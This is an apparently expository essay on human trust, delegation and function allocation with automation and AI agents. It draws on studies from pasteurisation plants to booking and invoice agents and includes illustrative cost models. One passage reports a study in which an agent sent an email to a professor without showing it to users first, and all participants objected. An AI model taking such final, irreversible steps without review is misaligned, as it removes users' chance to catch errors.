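*Agency in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zafari and Koeszegi, 2022) describes two experiments with workplace robots. In one, participants watched a video of a person and a robot assembling a product and imagined themselves in that person's place. The robot either behaved predictably or took unpredictable actions that its human partner had not suggested. Participants who saw a lot of agency in the robot had a more negative attitude to it only if they also felt they had little control. Since the more autonomous robot was also less predictable, it is hard to tell whether they disliked its autonomy or its unpredictability.

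In the other experiment, a humanoid robot called Pepper talked to people while they built a house of cards. It either gave simple encouragement or guided them on the goal and their progress. People who got encouragement felt more capable of working with the robot. Zafari and Koeszegi consider this feeling crucial for developing trust, but it is a belief about oneself, and a person could have it without trusting the robot. Their chapter reports the direction of both results but no effect sizes, and neither experiment measured reliance.

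### Trust after a mistake

Findings conflict on how people react when a human-like machine makes a mistake. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's trust fell more slowly when the agent making errors was human-like. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design in language models, cites studies in which saying "I" and using emotional language made a model seem more credible but also raised users' expectations, so a single failure could leave them angrier and less satisfied.

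These findings may both be right, because they concern different reactions. People feel angry or dissatisfied about what has just happened, while trust is about what they expect the agent to do next. If the agent books Dana into a hotel for the wrong week, she may be furious because it had seemed attentive, but still expect it to get the next booking right. She could also stay calm and never use it again. The kind of error probably matters too, since one wrong answer in a series of advice questions does little harm, whereas a customer with a failed order has lost something.

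Which reaction is better for her depends on whether the mistake was a rare slip. If it was, slow-changing trust can help, because she keeps using an agent that is usually right. If it was the first sign that the agent can't handle bookings across two time zones, the same trust gives the agent a chance to repeat the mistake. Calibrated trust would depend on what the error reveals about the agent's ability, which she can't judge from its friendly manner. An experiment could test this by giving people human-like and plain versions of an agent, having some versions make one isolated error and others repeat it, and recording both how people felt and how much they checked afterwards.

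### From reliance to control

Some evidence suggests that people who regard a machine as an equal also leave it with duties that are still theirs. Weyer's group built a computer simulation in which participants drove a car together with an assistance system. The experimenters gave them three goals to pursue throughout: complete laps, keep to the speed limits and avoid accidents. Over seven runs of about two minutes each, the experimenters changed who steered and who controlled the speed. According to Weyer, participants treated the assistant as an equal partner and gave an action the same weight whether they or the assistant performed it.

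After each run, the experimenters asked participants which goals the assistant had been pursuing, and the answers varied widely. Many participants assumed that if the assistant had taken over an action, it had also taken over one of the goals, so they could drop that goal themselves. Similarly, Dana might assume that because the agent chooses the hotel, it also checks that the hotel is near the meeting. Participants could make this mistake just by misunderstanding what the assistant was doing, even if they didn't trust it unusually much. But the experiment did not compare them with people who saw the assistant as a tool, so it cannot show that seeing it as a partner caused the misunderstanding.

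A result about blame seems to contradict this. In one of the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in the processing of bank loans. Those whose teammate was an AI took more responsibility for the outcome (47.8 on a 100-point scale) than those whose teammate was a person (40.8). The difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study also measured responsibility after something had gone wrong, whereas the drivers were deciding what to attend to while the car was moving, so someone could neglect a goal while driving and still accept all the blame later.

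Feeling in control is also different from having it. When Weyer's group surveyed 118 drivers in 2010, those with more assistance systems in their cars felt more in control, but the survey did not test how well they could step in. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Counting how often Dana opens an itinerary, or asking whether she feels in control, would therefore be a poor test of whether a friendlier agent has reduced her control.

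Partner-like design can also change control without affecting trust first. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes Team Agent, an AI agent that its developers embedded in real work teams. It had its own account and took part in group chats, shared documents and code repositories. The developers instructed it to be friendly and social so that people would treat it as a teammate rather than just a tool. Team members could change which files it could open, as they would for a human colleague. This is convenient and lets the team control access. But people may share a whole project folder with a new colleague out of habit. If they do the same for an agent, they expand what it can do without deciding how far to trust it.

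### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and robots, defend the idea of human-machine teams on the grounds that people and machines rarely do their parts of a job in isolation. Some dependence is unavoidable, as when the agent can't book anything until Dana gives it the dates. Other dependence is optional but useful. Dana could find a hotel alone, for example, but would do better with the agent's list of recent complaints about noise. In Johnson and Bradshaw's approach, called coactive design, the designer works out these dependencies first and then builds the machine to support them.

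They propose that each party must be able to see what the other is doing and what state it is in (observability), anticipate what it will do well enough to plan around it (predictability), and influence what it does (directability). All three requirements would give Dana more control, since she has to see a search to correct it. Aviation researchers similarly define a human-autonomy team as people and automated systems that depend on each other and must coordinate to complete a task. An agent can meet these requirements and fit this definition without having a name or making small talk.

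The objection to calling an agent a "teammate" is that people take the word in its everyday sense. A human teammate uses judgement, so if the meeting moved to Porto, a human assistant would question a hotel in Lisbon without being asked. People also expect a teammate to be on their side. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, the word suggests benevolence and integrity as well as ability. If it leads Dana to expect all three from an agent that has only ability, she may skip a check she would have made with a tool.

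There is little direct evidence that calling an agent a partner makes people trust it more, and some evidence that it makes them more cautious. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and software developers described hesitating when a language model was meant to act as a teammate in reasoning or decisions. They delayed, restricted or avoided technically capable systems because they couldn't tell who would answer for mistakes. One researcher said that once a system feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Participants were more comfortable with a model as a teammate for brainstorming and early design, where a person would still interpret its output.

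So the word could cause overtrust in one office and undertrust in another, depending on whether people first think of a loyal colleague or of an awkward conversation about who was at fault. This doesn't affect Johnson and Bradshaw's argument, which is about what a machine lets people see and change. A designer can follow it without using the word. An agent that showed Dana the hotels it had rejected, told her what it was about to book and let her put a hotel back on the list would meet their requirements even if everyone in her company called it a tool.

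## When do people hand over control, and when do they take it back?

An operator who can switch a machine between automatic and manual control has to decide repeatedly which to use. In the early 1990s, the researchers John Lee and Neville Moray recorded these decisions in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where the aim is to heat a liquid enough to kill germs without spoiling it. Operators could run each of the plant's two pumps and its heater automatically or by hand.

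### The pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment. Participants ran the plant 60 times over three days, with the first ten runs as training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each run. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked. On runs 26 and 40 the experimenters made the pump respond inaccurately, and trust fell steeply both times.

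After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered over several runs. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each run as depending on trust on the previous run, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In a model like this, the loss of trust is largest just after a brief fault and then shrinks by a constant proportion each run. In an invented example, trust might be four points lower just after the fault, two points lower one run later and one point lower the run after that. Lee and See report that when a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

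Trust did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See think this may be because an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it. If Dana stops using her booking agent after one bad hotel, she won't find out whether its next fifty bookings would have been fine. Operators rightly kept their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of the faulty one.

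In other experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers a tenth too little, but not for one whose error varies unpredictably.

It is less clear what people base their trust on before they have seen a machine work. Muir and Moray (1996, *Trust in automation. Part II*) found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that trust began as faith in the machine and only later depended on its dependability and predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021, *Revisiting human-machine trust*) repeated the procedure with undergraduates, dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

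### Trust minus self-confidence

Two operators with the same trust in a pump controller may use it differently because one of them is a better manual operator, or thinks so. In 1994 Lee and Moray expressed this as a difference. People leaned towards automatic control when their trust in the controller exceeded their confidence in their own skill, and towards manual control when it was the other way round. In simplified form, their equation was:

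use on this run = *a* × use on the last run + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance

Here *a* and *b* are weights estimated from the data. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that a model of this kind accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The model also fit the results of a further experiment with different faults, where the personal biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

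That is a very good fit for a psychological model, but some of it probably comes from the first term. Someone who ran the pump by hand on the last run is likely to do so again, so the last run's choice would predict this run's fairly well even if trust hardly mattered. The percentages therefore measure how well the whole equation fits, and the difference between trust and self-confidence accounts for only part of that fit.

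The difference also leads to good decisions only if people judge their own skill correctly. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation copied the participants' performance, so the two were equally good, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. In a study of drivers, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were surer of themselves. That reaction seems sensible, because a driver who knows the streets can navigate well without the aid.

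Overconfidence was more dangerous in the pasteurisation plant. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disturbed the operators' manual control and found that very few switched to automatic. The others continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch from automatic to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible. The comparison is slightly unfair, because those operators had no choice, whereas someone struggling by hand can hope that the next adjustment will work. Still, it shows that people can keep control for too long as well as give it up too easily.

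### When is a check worth making?

Dana's third option is to use the agent and check its work. The earlier calculation about her itineraries assumed that a check catches every mistake. A slightly fuller model, meant only as an illustration, drops that assumption.

Suppose the agent gets a booking right with probability *p*, and an uncaught error costs *L*. A check costs *c* and catches an error with probability *d*, and a caught error costs nothing. Without a check, Dana's average cost per booking is (1 − *p*)*L*. With a check, it is *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*, where the second term is the average cost of the errors she misses. Checking therefore lowers her average cost when (1 − *p*)*dL* is greater than *c*.

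Suppose an error costs €500, and a check costs €5 and catches 60% of errors. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the check saves 0.02 × 0.6 × €500 = €6 on average, so it is worth making. At 99%, it saves only €3 and isn't worth making. The break-even point is about 98.3% accuracy.

Experience would hardly help Dana tell these two agents apart. Over 100 bookings, the better agent has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, and the worse one has a 13% chance. Checking the 98% agent also stops being worthwhile if she skims the itinerary and catches only 40% of errors, because the check then saves only €4. This could well happen, since people tend to get worse at noticing errors when errors are rare.

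People seem to adjust their checking in the direction the model predicts. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Lee and See also mention Moray's suggestion that infrequent monitoring may be the best balance between the effort of looking and the chance of a failure. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of overtrust by itself, because someone who checks as often as she should will still miss some.

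The way people revise their trust is harder to reconcile with the model. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants first chose which of two pictures they had seen before, then saw the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. Their trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded. It also fell more after a failure when their final answer was wrong, although the aid's recommendation was equally bad whether they got the answer right or wrong.

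Only the second of these reactions is clearly a bias. When a machine is usually right, a failure carries more information than a success. Suppose Dana thinks it equally likely that her agent is right 98% or 99% of the time. One more good booking barely changes those odds, but one bad booking makes 98% twice as likely as 99%. This raises the average saving from a check from €4.50 to €5, which is what the check costs. A single mistake can therefore be a good reason to start checking if the decision was already close.

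### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Giving up on a machine is harder to defend when the alternative is worse. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

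Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made an estimate, such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They adjusted their estimates more towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from other people. Their preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

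These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing the algorithm make errors, whereas Logg's mostly had no feedback on its performance. The participants also made different kinds of decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handing a task to an AI without seeing its output from deciding whether to adopt a suggestion it has already made. Dietvorst's participants did the first, because they committed to a whole series of forecasts in advance. Logg's did the second and could move as far towards each piece of advice as they liked. Dana might consider the agent's hotel suggestions one at a time but refuse to let it book a month of travel without seeing its choices first.

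Experts, and people comparing an algorithm with themselves, show weaker appreciation of algorithms. Lee and Moray's difference between trust and self-confidence would also predict this, because both groups are likely to have more self-confidence.

Later reviews support the idea that people's willingness to hand over control depends largely on the task. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't require treating them as individuals. By that rule, Dana would welcome the agent's help comparing fares but be warier of letting it choose a hotel where she will sleep well. An earlier review by Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020) also listed people's wish to decide for themselves as one cause of algorithm aversion.

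If the wish to make one's own decisions is an important reason people keep control, they should resist delegating to humans as well. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) tested this with two paid laboratory tasks, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human agent, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be a preference for making one's own decisions, which a more accurate algorithm would not remove.

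People will give up some control if the benefits are good enough. When Schaap asked people in an experiment to choose between forms of automated decision-making, they weighed control against benefits, and the balance depended on the context. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A designer who wants a traveler to accept an agent's itineraries might therefore do better to let her move a flight by an hour than to show her the agent's accuracy record.

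### High trust with a check

Most of these experiments offered people a choice between an algorithm's answer and an alternative. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) included checking as an explicit option. The study recruited 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, at the Politecnico di Milano. Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each, such as what someone did after picking up a blanket. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI. Some groups saw answers from a Google model, in some cases with deliberate errors added, while others saw the correct answers.

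After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said what they would do if they needed a summary of a similar video. They could reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result independently, or delegate fully. Across the 392 trials they chose verification 58.7% of the time, rejection 29.1% and full delegation 12.2%.

Trust and delegation were correlated (r = 0.52). The link was also strong within individuals. When someone's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher, with a plausible range of 7 to 31.

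Even so, people kept control in 79.3% of the trials where they gave a high trust rating. Chiatti and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and 4 as high, but participants delegated fully in 12% of the trials they rated 3 and 42% of those they rated 4. It is consistent to rate a machine 3 out of 4 and still want to check its work. Participants delegated fully in only three of the 175 trials with lower trust ratings.

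Participants became more willing to delegate over the session, although their trust did not rise in the same way. With each further task, the odds of a stronger choice to delegate rose by about 22%. The statistical evidence is thin, and Chiatti and colleagues note that the increase could reflect learning, growing comfort or tiredness. If it is real, a designer who tracked only trust would not notice people delegating more.

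Half the participants could also inspect and edit a diagram of what the AI had supposedly seen in the video. They were more willing to delegate, but their delegation did not match their trust any better. The groups were small and the estimates very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a display people can inspect will make them more careful, since they may relax because they know they could check.

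The study's main weakness is that participants only said what they would do on a future task. They never handed one over, and their choice had no effect on the next trial. An imaginary check takes no time or effort, so *c* in the checking model is zero and any imperfect agent is worth checking. The 58.7% may therefore overstate how often the same students would verify a summary at the end of a long day. Chiatti and colleagues propose to record "delegation traces" in future work: how much of a task people hand over, what they inspect afterwards and whether they take control back. For now, field data on AI agents are a better guide to what people do when checking takes time.

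### Who starts the handover

Operators in the pasteurisation plant chose when to switch. Newer software often starts the handover itself, as when an e-mail program finishes a sentence or an assistant offers to draft a presentation. *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) compared handovers started by the user with handovers started by the system. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), the 2024 findings suggest that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the handover themselves. When the system starts it, they may react against what feels like a loss of freedom.

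Wounded pride may be part of the reason. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague, then rate statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Unrequested help from the AI felt more threatening than requested help (average scores of 2.70 and 2.37). The gap was about three times as large for the colleague (2.83 and 1.83), mostly because a colleague's requested help felt so unthreatening. Workers who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the helper again.

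In a second experiment, with 571 people, an AI that asked first did not avoid this problem. Threat averaged 2.47 when people had requested the help, 2.93 when the AI offered it and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when the AI had already produced a draft. The last two scores were not significantly different. Both experiments measured reactions to an imagined scene and found modest effects, so they can't show how many people would switch such a feature off. Even if a permission request does nothing for Dana's pride, it lets her stop a €900 booking, a benefit that Harari and Amir did not measure.

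Pochampally and colleagues found that users can want an agent to ask permission even when they gave it the task themselves. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files and send messages. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an e-mail to a professor. The students' trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 for this task and at least 3.80 for each of the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the e-mail task and at most 2.85 for the others. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the message without showing it to them first.

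One participant admitted telling the agent to send the e-mail once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept that the agent did the job competently but wish it had asked before taking the last step. The researchers suspect that people react this way because sending an e-mail affects others and can't be undone, but they acknowledge that the e-mail task differed from the other tasks in several ways. It also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have come from how the e-mail was written.

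People seem to treat "write this" and "send it" as two handovers, even when they ask for both in one sentence. When people start a handover themselves, they have had a chance to compare the agent's ability at that task with their own, and they know there will be something to check. If the agent goes from searching to paying without being asked, they haven't made that comparison. If it also doesn't tell them, they can't catch an error before the payment, however careful they are.

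There is a case for letting the system start some handovers, as with the operators who kept manual control until the plant failed. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes systems that adjust how much control they take based on measures such as their own confidence or an estimate of the user's competence. Such a system might have prevented that failure, but it might also take over from someone who is doing well if it underestimates their competence.

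A system can also start a handover back to a person. When an autopilot disconnects on its own, the pilot must take over and may have been thinking about something else. Lee and Moray's equation has no term for this forced handover because it predicts what operators choose.

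## How do designers decide which functions go to the machine?

The operators in the pasteurisation plant could switch a pump between automatic and manual control because somebody had built in both options. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks people do and which machines do. This happens before anyone uses the system, and it limits what users can later hand over or take back.

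*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), describes three strategies: automate everything that technology allows, give each task to whichever party does it better, or choose the cheapest division. Automating everything leaves people with the tasks that designers found too hard or too expensive to automate, which may not add up to a sensible job. The FAA's *Automation*, a design standard from the US aviation regulator, permits automating a function only if this improves performance without reducing people's involvement or awareness. Choosing the cheapest division depends on cost forecasts, which are difficult to get right. Giving each task to the better party sounds the most reasonable, though it requires the designer to know who is better at what.

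### The Fitts list

In 1951, a group of American psychologists listed what people and machines each do better, in a report on air navigation and traffic control edited by Paul Fitts. Johnson's report for NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, reprints the list. The psychologists considered people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule) and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, deductive reasoning and calculation, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the approach later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are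 better at, machines are better at".

Machines have since overtaken people in most of the abilities once listed as human strengths. Sensors detect fainter signals than eyes and ears do, and software recognises many kinds of pattern, including faces, at least as well as people. Computers store far more than anyone can remember, and language models and search engines have made them good at finding the relevant fact too. Machine learning is a form of induction that uses more examples than anyone could read in a lifetime. AI agents can also improvise, often finding another route when they hit an obstacle. Judgment is harder to score because it depends partly on values. Two competent managers can disagree about whether to pay a struggling supplier early, and a model that gives the same answer as one of them doesn't prove the other wrong.

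Language models also lack some of the strengths that the list gives to machines. An ordinary program does the same thing with the same input every time, whereas a language model may read two identical invoices differently. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil whose designers kept each chain of reasoning short, typically three or four steps in one system, because they did not consider language models reliable enough over longer chains. In another of the company's systems, conventional software checks the models' conclusions. Designers today therefore often divide work among a language model, an ordinary program and a person. The model might read a supplier's letter, the program add up the figures, and the person decide what to do about the supplier.

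The 1951 report was more cautious than its reputation. Its contributors wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build, and they doubted that a person could reliably monitor a complex machine and take over when it failed. Fitts later thought that making a list had been a mistake.

### Ten levels

The list suggests that each task goes to either the person or the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a range of arrangements in between. Their scale, as Johnson gives it, is roughly as follows.

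| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point of giving the computer the job to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person can ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and takes it if the person approves |
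| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the person plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job, then has to report what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to report it |

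The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If Dana is asleep on a plane when her booking agent finds a fare, a level 5 agent buys nothing and a level 6 agent buys the ticket. At levels 7 to 9 she also can't prevent the purchase, and the levels differ only in what she finds out afterwards. That difference can matter a lot if she has a right to cancel.

### Four stages, each with its own level

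A single number can't describe the level of automation well when a system does several different things. A radar may find aircraft on its own, for example, while a controller makes every decision about them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages correspond to a simple model of how people process information, and each gets its own level of automation. The ten-step scale, slightly reworded, applies most naturally to choosing an action. For the other stages, designers usually just speak of low, moderate or high automation.

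Hornbæk and colleagues explain that software needs assumptions about costs and values to choose an action, but not to analyse. For example, a program that estimates a 70% chance that an invoice is a duplicate is only analysing. If it also refuses to pay, somebody has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much annoyance to a supplier is worth risking to avoid paying twice.

The designer starts with a provisional level of automation for each stage and evaluates the design in two rounds. In the primary round, the designer considers what workload the design would give the people working with it, how aware they would be of what is going on, how well they would monitor the machine, and whether they would lose skills. In the secondary round, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful its mistakes would be. After either round, the designer may go back and change a level.

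### An agent for supplier invoices

Suppose Dana's company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, and Ines in accounts handles them. The company wants an AI agent to do most of this work. All the figures here are invented.

At the first stage, the agent collects invoices from e-mail and extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account. High automation is easy to justify here because copying these details is dull work and a misreading does no harm until someone acts on it. The designer keeps the original invoice next to the extracted details so Ines can compare them.

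Analysis can be highly automated too. The agent matches each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, looks for duplicates and compares the bank account with the one on file. It has to show Ines what failed to match ("12 chairs ordered, 10 delivered"), because with only a risk score she would have to redo the analysis.

The designer first picks level 5 for choosing an action, which means Ines approves every payment. The agent carries out the action by sending the approved payments to the bank.

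The primary round exposes a problem with level 5. If Ines spends two minutes on each invoice, approvals take 67 hours a month. Nearly all the invoices are fine, so after a few weeks she would probably be clicking "approve" every few seconds and have little real control. The designer therefore moves the 1,600 routine invoices to level 6. These match their orders exactly, are for less than €1,000 and come from known suppliers with unchanged bank details. The agent lists them each afternoon and pays the ones Ines hasn't removed by the next afternoon.

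The other 400 invoices move down to level 2. The agent lists the options, such as paying in part or querying the bill, without recommending any, so Ines has to look at the delivery note to decide. At five minutes each, these invoices take her 33 hours. She also checks 20 routine invoices a week in full, because someone who only sees odd invoices may forget what a normal one looks like.

In the secondary round, designers test these choices against reliability and cost. Suppose the agent gets one routine invoice in 200 wrong, and each mistake costs €40 to correct because regular suppliers usually credit overpayments. With 1,600 invoices a month, that means eight mistakes, costing €320. Checking every invoice would cost €1,600 of Ines's time and save €224 if she caught 70% of the mistakes. Level 6 is therefore good enough for routine invoices.

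A changed bank account needs different treatment, because fraudsters send convincing invoices with a real supplier's name and their own account number. If one change request in 100 is fraudulent and the average loss is €8,000, a phone call that costs €10 and exposes 90% of frauds saves €72 on average. The designer therefore gives this function to Ines instead of the agent. She rings the supplier on the number already on file and enters the new account herself, so this one small action is fully manual within a mostly automatic stage.

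### Does a machine replace work or change it?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the assumption behind this procedure, that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative. It changes how people work and makes them adapt their skills and routines, so a table of who does what is out of date once the machine is in use. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

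Cockpits provide some evidence for this. Johnson reports a 1989 survey by Earl Wiener in which more than half the pilots of highly automated aircraft agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. They did less work by hand but had to program the flight computer, often during the approach, when they were already busy. Johnson takes the survey to show that workload had gone up, but the pilots agreed only that it had not gone down, and these are opinions rather than measurements. Still, even an unchanged workload would surprise a designer who had counted the tasks moved to the machine.

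An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested how automating part or all of a targeting task affected pilots' other work. Twelve pilots in a simulator had to follow a flight path, watch a panel of lights and gauges, and attack ground targets. In one condition they did everything by hand. In another, the computer found and identified each target but left the pilot to release the weapon, and in a third it released the weapon too. Hancock expected full automation of the targeting to leave pilots the most attention for their other tasks. Pilots followed the flight path better with either kind of automation than with none, but they responded to the lights and gauges faster when the targeting was partly automated and they released the weapon themselves than when the computer handled all the targeting.

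Hancock explains this by arguing that a fully automated task becomes a monitoring task. The experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the automatic system had correctly destroyed, and keeping count added to their work. But someone responsible for a weapon would presumably monitor it without being told to.

Parasuraman and colleagues can reply that they never assumed simple substitution. They write in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and the primary round of evaluation is meant to catch such changes. It caught that Ines's approvals would have become a reflex. But the designer still has to foresee the change, and some changes come from people outside the design. Once colleagues learn that matching invoices go through without questions, they may start writing purchase orders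 after the goods arrive, so that everything matches. None of the four stages would have prompted the designer to think of that.

Dekker and Woods's alternative also has a gap. Asking how Ines and the invoice agent can get along doesn't settle whether the agent can send money, and the engineer who builds it has to decide that. Johnson and Bradshaw's coactive design, which starts from how the parties depend on each other, tries to address both questions. The engineer can use it to work out what Ines must be able to see and change, but someone still has to decide whether she or the agent sends the payment.

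### What a level leaves out

Another complaint is that a level of automation describes the machine in detail and the person's job hardly at all. Johnson argues that designers who start with what automation can do leave people the remaining functions, which are scattered across the work. People must also watch for conditions the automation can't handle, a duty that may be missing from every description of the system. They may also remain responsible for results they can't judge or change. The invoice design comes close to this, because the company would hold Ines responsible for 1,600 payments a month that she had a day to stop but no time to read.

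Some practitioners who tried to work with levels gave up on them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report for the FAA on airlines that had written explicit levels into their policies for pilots. Several found that the levels implied a ranking that didn't exist. A pilot can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately, and nobody could say whether using the autopilot without the automatic throttle was a higher or lower level than the reverse. These airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

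Levels of automation also don't address questions that arise when several people work with several machines. Jamieson and Skraaning met some of these while planning highly automated nuclear plants. They had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that communicates on behalf of them all, and whether a single crew member should handle the exchange or everyone should hear it.

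The human factors researcher David Kaber has defended levels of automation while admitting many of their faults. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who were replying to his article, he argues that levels are handy, that designers have nothing better, and that the car industry's adoption of a scale for automated driving shows that people can use them. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the driving scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how the car moves. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

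Giving each function its own level would have solved the airlines' ranking problem. Jamieson and Skraaning object that with enough separate scales, each design becomes a unique case and the levels can no longer be used to make general predictions. That seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants a checklist. Having to consider the four stages one at a time kept the invoice agent's designer from giving the agent as much freedom to pay as to read.

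### The missing data

To say that a machine does a task better than a person, designers need measurements of both under the conditions in which they will work. Fitts and his colleagues called for research to provide these measurements. In 1985 the engineer Harold Price wrote of the data on human performance, "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will" (quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning).

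Data on how different levels of automation affect people are also scarce, at least outside the laboratory. The main attempt to combine them, by Onnasch and colleagues in 2014, covered 18 experiments, only four of which had participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study with licensed nuclear operators to those four and looked at the five alone. They list 15 correlations between the degree of automation and an outcome such as task performance, workload or awareness of the situation. Twelve are zero, two are strongly positive and one is strongly negative.

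A zero in Jamieson and Skraaning's table can mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, because the method ranked two levels differently only when the difference between them was statistically significant. Experienced pilots and nuclear operators are hard to recruit in large numbers, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method. The table can't establish that levels make no difference to experts, but it does show that a control room designer who uses general predictions from levels is relying mostly on results from students who had a few hours' training.

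Kaber proposes a research programme with more finely graded levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning think the concept of levels is itself at fault, because it has produced imprecise predictions for more than 65 years. They think researchers should build prototypes and test them in realistic simulators with their intended users.

High-volume office work is an easier case than a nuclear plant. Dana's company could run the agent alongside Ines for a month without letting it pay anyone, and compare 2,000 pairs of decisions. Measuring how many errors she catches would take more effort, because someone would have to plant errors in the invoices without telling her. The results would also apply only to that version of the agent, so February's figures might be useless if the vendor replaced the language model in March.

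### Changing the division during operation

The designs so far fix the division of work in advance. Adaptive allocation changes it while the system is running, usually to keep the person from having too much or too little to do. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the history of the idea and reviews methods for classifying an operator's "functional state", which researchers try to infer from measures such as heart rate or brain activity. Simpler triggers for a change include a missed alarm, a particular phase of flight or a growing queue.

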